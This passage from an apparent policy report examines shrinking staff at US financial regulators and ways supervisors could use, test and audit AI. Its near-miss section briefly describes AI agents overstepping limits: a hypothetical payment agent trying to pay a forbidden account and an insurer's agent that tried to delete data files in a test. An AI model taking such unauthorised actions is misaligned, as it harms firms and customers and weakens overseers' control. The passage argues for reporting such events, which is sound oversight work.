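None of these studies tested AI, so they can't show how much supervision an authority would lose if software took over part of the work. The thrift case is suggestive because the Home Loan Banks split the job between examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked thrifts' books for technical breaches of the rules. Supervisors judged the loans and the managers, and could press a thrift's directors to change course. AI could now do much of the examiners' work, but most of the staff the district lost were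 supervisors. Examinations also fell by 28%, so the study can't separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of having fewer examinations.

The 250 borrowed staff stopped the extra risk-taking even though they knew little about the local thrifts. Managers seem to have responded to people who turned up and could take action. Software that reads reports wouldn't have that effect by itself, though it could give supervisors more time for visits. Examiners also learn things that public data doesn't reveal, and being on site and close to the bank makes their findings more informative, according to research summarised in slides from Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026).

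Suppose an authority has 100 supervisors who each spend three days a week gathering information and two days questioning banks, which gives 200 days of questioning a week. If 20 leave, the other 80 must each spend two and a half days questioning banks to reach the same total, so AI has to save them 17% of their gathering time. If a third leave, it has to save 33%. If two thirds leave, each remaining supervisor would have to question banks six days a week. By this arithmetic, AI could plausibly make up for moderate cuts, but not for the largest ones.

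American authorities mostly cut staff first. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that none of the seven federal financial regulators was using generative AI to supervise firms or markets, though they did use other kinds of AI. The Federal Reserve's examiners, for instance, had a tool to search a bank's examination documents, which often number from 100 to more than 1,000.

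### Who is left to do the work

The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises more than 2,700 banks, had about 6,400 employees in January 2025, according to Banking Dive. By early 2026 it had about 5,137, according to the *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) from the FDIC's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the offices responsible for complex banks and for handling bank failures each lost roughly 20% of their staff.

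In December 2025, Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, defended the cuts, which were to include nearly 330 examiners. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Workforce Cuts Won’t Detract From Agency Mission, Hill Says* (2025) quotes him as saying that the FDIC had found places to reduce headcount "without sacrificing our ability to fulfill our core responsibilities". But the inspector general warned that the losses had left the FDIC less equipped to supervise banks or respond quickly when they fail, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC losing institutional memory with staff drop, watchdog says*.

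The other American bodies have made or planned similar cuts.

| Body | Staffing |
|---|---|
| FDIC | About 6,400 in January 2025, about 5,137 in early 2026 |
| OCC | Planned to cut almost a third, then offered further buyouts in 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Planned in October 2025 to cut supervision staff by 30% |
| Office of Financial Research | 196 at the start of 2025, about 100 at the end, with a further 30% cut planned |

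The OCC figures are the least certain. *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*, an article on Risk.net, cites unnamed sources who said some teams were losing well over two thirds of their staff. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in December that the OCC had offered buyouts to another 250 people, about 10% of its workforce, which implies that it had around 2,500 employees at the time. The Federal Reserve figure comes from ABA Banking Journal (2025).

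The Office of Financial Research, a small part of the Treasury, studies risks across the financial system, including hedge funds and short-term lending markets. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) gives the figures for the office's decline. If many funds began to depend on one AI model, this office would be well placed to notice it.

Total headcount is a poor guide to how many people can test an AI system. The Bank of England, the FCA and the ECB all publish their staff numbers, but they don't seem to publish how many of their staff have that skill. The ECB has given the number of people who use its AI tools, but a supervisor can search documents with Athena without being able to find a fault in a bank's model.

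Authorities can't match what American banks pay their top data and AI staff. But Britain's AI Security Institute has built a technical team while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000, so some good people will evidently work for much less, though the institute can also offer them early access to unreleased models, which a financial authority can't. Pay also isn't always limited by tax revenue. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets about 94% of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises and none from Congress, according to its budget documents.

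### What the credit union regulator can't inspect

Skilled staff also need legal powers. Credit unions are lenders owned by their members, and most are too small to build their own AI, so they buy it. But in the US, their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can't examine the companies that supply it. The three main bank regulators have had that power over banks' suppliers since 1962.

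In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA the same power. Congress hadn't done so by 2025, so GAO repeated the request. GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on models, last updated in 2016, covered only interest rate risk models, although credit unions now use models to approve loans and detect fraud. The NCUA broadly agreed to review its guidance. Its chairman was less supportive of the new power, and warned that suppliers might offer credit unions fewer or worse services.

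His concern is reasonable if an examination costs a small supplier more than its credit union business is worth. The regulator could limit examinations to suppliers that serve many credit unions.

The FDIC's experience suggests that the power to examine suppliers won't achieve much by itself. The *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) describes an audit of the FDIC's programme for examining banks' most important suppliers. The auditors found that the FDIC had set no goals or measures to show whether the programme worked. They also called the method for choosing suppliers highly subjective and poorly documented, though the bank regulators were developing a better one.

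### Specialists, secondees and retrained examiners

Most supervisors have to take a bank's word for how its AI behaves. A specialist testing team would help them check. The best precedent in finance is the ECB's review of internal models, which found thousands of faults but took five years. An authority that hired 15 specialists at a full cost of £250,000 each would spend £3.75 million a year. If each test took three people four weeks, and each specialist worked 44 weeks a year, the team could run 55 tests a year. It would have to concentrate on essential systems and on products that many firms share. To avoid the FDIC's mistake, it should also record from the start how many serious faults it finds that the firms had missed.

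Secondments, in which a bank or AI company lends an employee to the authority for about a year, are a quicker way to get people who know how firms use AI. Authorities have long borrowed staff from banks, but nobody seems to have measured whether it improves supervision. The authority also loses the secondee's knowledge when she leaves, unless someone there has worked alongside her.

Most supervision will still fall to generalists. They should be able to recognise when a bank's test results don't support its claims, but they don't need to know how to build a model. GAO found that American regulators had begun to train staff on AI. Three private-sector organisations told GAO they worried that inexperienced examiners would make unnecessary demands, and GAO thinks training could help. But a new FDIC examiner needs about four years to qualify, according to Reg Report's *Report finds workplace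 environment in wake of sexual harassment charges* (2024), so a replacement hired in 2026 would be ready around 2030.

Examiners also need up-to-date instructions. CIGFO notes that the Federal Reserve's procedures for examining small banks' IT were out of date, and that its regional Reserve Banks trained examiners differently. Better procedures would cost much less than a new team and could help every examination.

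### Data feeds and their limits

A bank's quarterly report may be months old by the time a supervisor reads it, while an AI system can change the bank's holdings in an afternoon. Continuous data feeds reduce that delay. The National Bank of Rwanda already pulls data directly from the systems of the firms it supervises, in some cases every 15 minutes.

Receiving data faster doesn't make it more reliable. After the Little Rock office moved, the affected thrifts reported slightly higher capital ratios than their peers, even though their core capital fell by about 1% of assets, because they made more use of accounting devices that counted as capital. A supervisor who watched the reported ratio every minute would have concluded that the thrifts were getting safer.

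A more recent example is Pulaski Savings Bank, a one-branch Chicago bank that failed in January 2025. CIGFO reports that the bank owed depositors at least $20.7 million that didn't appear in its core financial system. Any data feed from that system would have left out the same deposits. To find them, someone has to compare the bank's records with an independent source, for example by asking a sample of customers for their balances.

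Feeds also put confidential data in one place. Early in a review of the Federal Reserve's platform for supervising the largest banks, auditors found that users could see more sensitive information than their assignments seemed to require. An authority should fix that kind of problem before it connects new feeds.

### Testing with real customers

Since late 2025, the FCA has run a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with real customers while the regulator watches and advises. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and the FCA brought in Advai, a British company that tests AI, as its technical partner.

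The scheme helps because tests before launch cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose a bank lets an AI assistant answer 2,000 customers' questions about overdrafts, and the assistant gives wrong answers to 1% of customers overall but to 6% of those who don't write English well. The bank can fix this before another million customers use the assistant, and the FCA learns what to look for at other banks.

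The FCA doesn't seem to have published how often the trials found serious problems. Firms volunteer for the trials, so those with the weakest controls are probably missing. Economists at the BIS found that firms which joined the FCA's older sandbox for new financial products went on to raise about 15% more capital. That shows investors liked the scheme, but not that it improved supervision. A regulator that has helped a firm test a system may also find it awkward to criticise the system later, so different staff should supervise it after launch.

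### Learning from near misses

Suppose a bank's payment agent tries to send money to an account it isn't allowed to use, and a limit blocks it. Nobody loses anything, so the bank fixes the agent and tells no one. If the same thing happens once a year at each of 40 banks, each may dismiss it as a fluke. An authority that heard from all of them would see a pattern.

NASA has collected more than two million such reports since 1976 from American pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes the names before sharing what it learns and has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days usually avoids a penalty.

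No financial authority appears to run anything similar for AI agents. The EU's DORA requires firms to report major IT incidents and lets them report serious cyber threats, but a blocked payment would rarely count as either. The FSB describes an insurer whose agent tried to delete data files during a test, which is the sort of event worth collecting.

The FCA would be poorly placed to receive these reports, because it can fine firms for what they disclose. A separate body could collect the reports and share the patterns without naming the firms. It would also need a short list of reportable events, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or getting round a limit. Without that list, it would receive thousands of trivial reports from careful firms and none from careless ones.

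### Registers and audits of authorities' own AI

Outsiders usually can't tell what an authority uses AI for, let alone whether the authority could manage without it. A public register would help with the first problem. American federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, and GAO relied on them to compare regulators. As of February 2025, the OCC hadn't published one.

To measure dependence, a register needs to record more than how AI is used. For each tool, the authority could list the supplier, the underlying model, the decisions the tool influences, and when staff last did the work without it. For the hypothetical central bank whose cash system took over in five years, that last entry would have been "never" every year. Some entries would have to stay confidential, because publishing what a fraud tool looks for would help criminals, but auditors and a parliamentary committee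 could see the full register.

An audit can establish whether an authority's tools work, which a register can't do because it records only what the authority says about them. GAO's review relied on documents and interviews, and most regulators told GAO that AI made them more efficient and effective. The Netherlands Court of Audit went further in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

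To test a tool that reads loan files, auditors could collect old files from banks whose problems later came to light and count how many warning signs the tool misses. They would need a fairly large set, because if the tool misses 4 out of 20 warning signs, its true miss rate could be from about 6% to 44%. With 40 misses out of 200, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%.

American financial regulators have inspectors general who could do this work, but at least one of their offices is shrinking too. The FDIC's office had 143 staff in March 2025 and expected to have 123 in 2026, according to FDIC OIG (2025). FDIC OIG's *FY27 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) provides for 97 full-time posts, about a third fewer than in 2025. An office with fewer staff and more duties is unlikely to start testing language models unless someone tells it to.

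### Regular work without AI

The studies of doctors suggest that people may lose some skill, or at least attention, when AI does part of their job. Authorities could guard against this by having supervisors do some of their ordinary work without AI, just as banks can practise running their services without it.

If a file takes one hour with AI and two without, a supervisor who does one file in every 20 unaided spends 5% more time on files. If the authority picks those files at random and has a second supervisor check a sample from both groups, it can also compare supervisors' work with and without AI, which nobody has yet done. That comparison would justify the extra time even if no one's skills were at risk.

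Airlines have faced the same problem for longer. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator still had no good way to tell how often pilots did so. A financial authority would therefore be wise to have staff review some files without AI as part of their normal workload, and to count those files.

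### Sharing experts across borders

A small country may be able to afford only one or two AI specialists, who would struggle to test a large bank's systems and might resign in the same year. If twenty authorities each paid for one specialist, they could share a team of twenty that spent about two and a half weeks a year with each authority.

The 250 staff who went to Texas in 1986 are the best evidence that borrowed experts can help. Eisenbach and colleagues give another reason to share staff. They found that supervisors' time was scarcer in some Federal Reserve districts than in others, and that this imbalance raised average distress among banks.

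Both examples come from one country, where the staff shared laws and a language. Across borders, each authority would need permission to show outsiders its banks' confidential files. Federated learning may let countries train a model together without exchanging records, but it doesn't give a specialist in Stockholm access to a Nairobi bank's files. The EU has gone furthest in supervising across borders, with the ECB's joint supervision of large banks and the small team that oversees critical suppliers. Elsewhere, authorities could start by sharing test cases and results for widely used AI products, since these tests reveal little confidential information about banks.

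A shared team would also be short-staffed during an international crisis, when all twenty authorities would want its help in the same week. The authorities should agree in advance whom it would help first, or each keep at least one specialist on their own staff.

### Whose interests the experts serve

People who understand AI in finance have mostly learned about it at banks and AI companies, and many who join a regulator will later return to them. An examiner who hopes to join a bank may go easy on it, which is a form of regulatory capture. She may also take confidential information with her. In 2014, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had moved to Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator.

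The evidence that regulators earn private-sector jobs by being lenient is more mixed. Eisenbach and colleagues cite research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that authorities tend to lose staff to the private sector during booms. More regulators also left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which doesn't fit well with the leniency idea. Banks may instead value people who know how to satisfy a tough regulator.

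American law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they examined. The rule covers banks, so an examiner who spent two years testing an AI supplier's products could probably join that supplier immediately. Authorities could close this gap through their employment contracts. A long ban would put off the people they most need, so a one-year ban with partial pay might be a reasonable compromise. Staff on secondment should not work on matters involving their own employer or its direct rivals.

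Consultants can supply skills quickly, as Oliver Wyman did when the ECB checked the euro area's largest banks in 2014. But consulting firms also sell advice to the companies that authorities oversee. In Australia, a PwC partner who was helping the government design tax rules for multinationals shared the confidential plans with colleagues, who used them to seek business from the companies affected. An authority that hires a firm to test a bank's AI should make sure the firm isn't also advising the bank on that AI.

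A slower risk is also that an authority relying on consultants never learns to do the work itself. If Advai left the FCA's scheme, the FCA would need staff who could repeat the tests. Authorities can reduce this dependence by requiring consultants to hand over their test cases and code, and by having one of their own employees run every second test.

### What each of the four views would accept

Nobody from the four camps seems to have taken a position on the whole list, so the table extends the arguments they have made.

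| View | Changes it would probably favour | Changes it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities need AI of their own | Specialist teams, data feeds, pooled expertise | Much routine work without AI |
| Existing rules and firms' accountability are enough | Training, secondments, voluntary live testing | Compulsory near-miss reports and data feeds |
| AI helps while people decide | Training, data feeds, audits of authorities' tools | Unaided work that uses up most of the time AI saves |
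| Some decisions should not depend on AI | Registers, audits, regular work without AI | Data feeds that only AI can read |

Danielsson and Uthemann might also accept some work done without AI, since they expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis. Supporters of existing rules have little reason to object to registers and audits of authorities' tools, which place no burden on firms. The most serious disagreement will probably be over data feeds, which could make an authority's own AI essential. The authority could keep collecting a short set of summary tables alongside the feed, at some cost to the banks that fill them in.

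Registers and a small share of work done without AI would be sensible places to start. Both take few resources, and they would show an authority how much it already depends on AI before it decides how many specialists to hire. An authority losing a fifth of its staff will find even these hard to fit in, and it may be tempted to use the time AI saves to justify further cuts.
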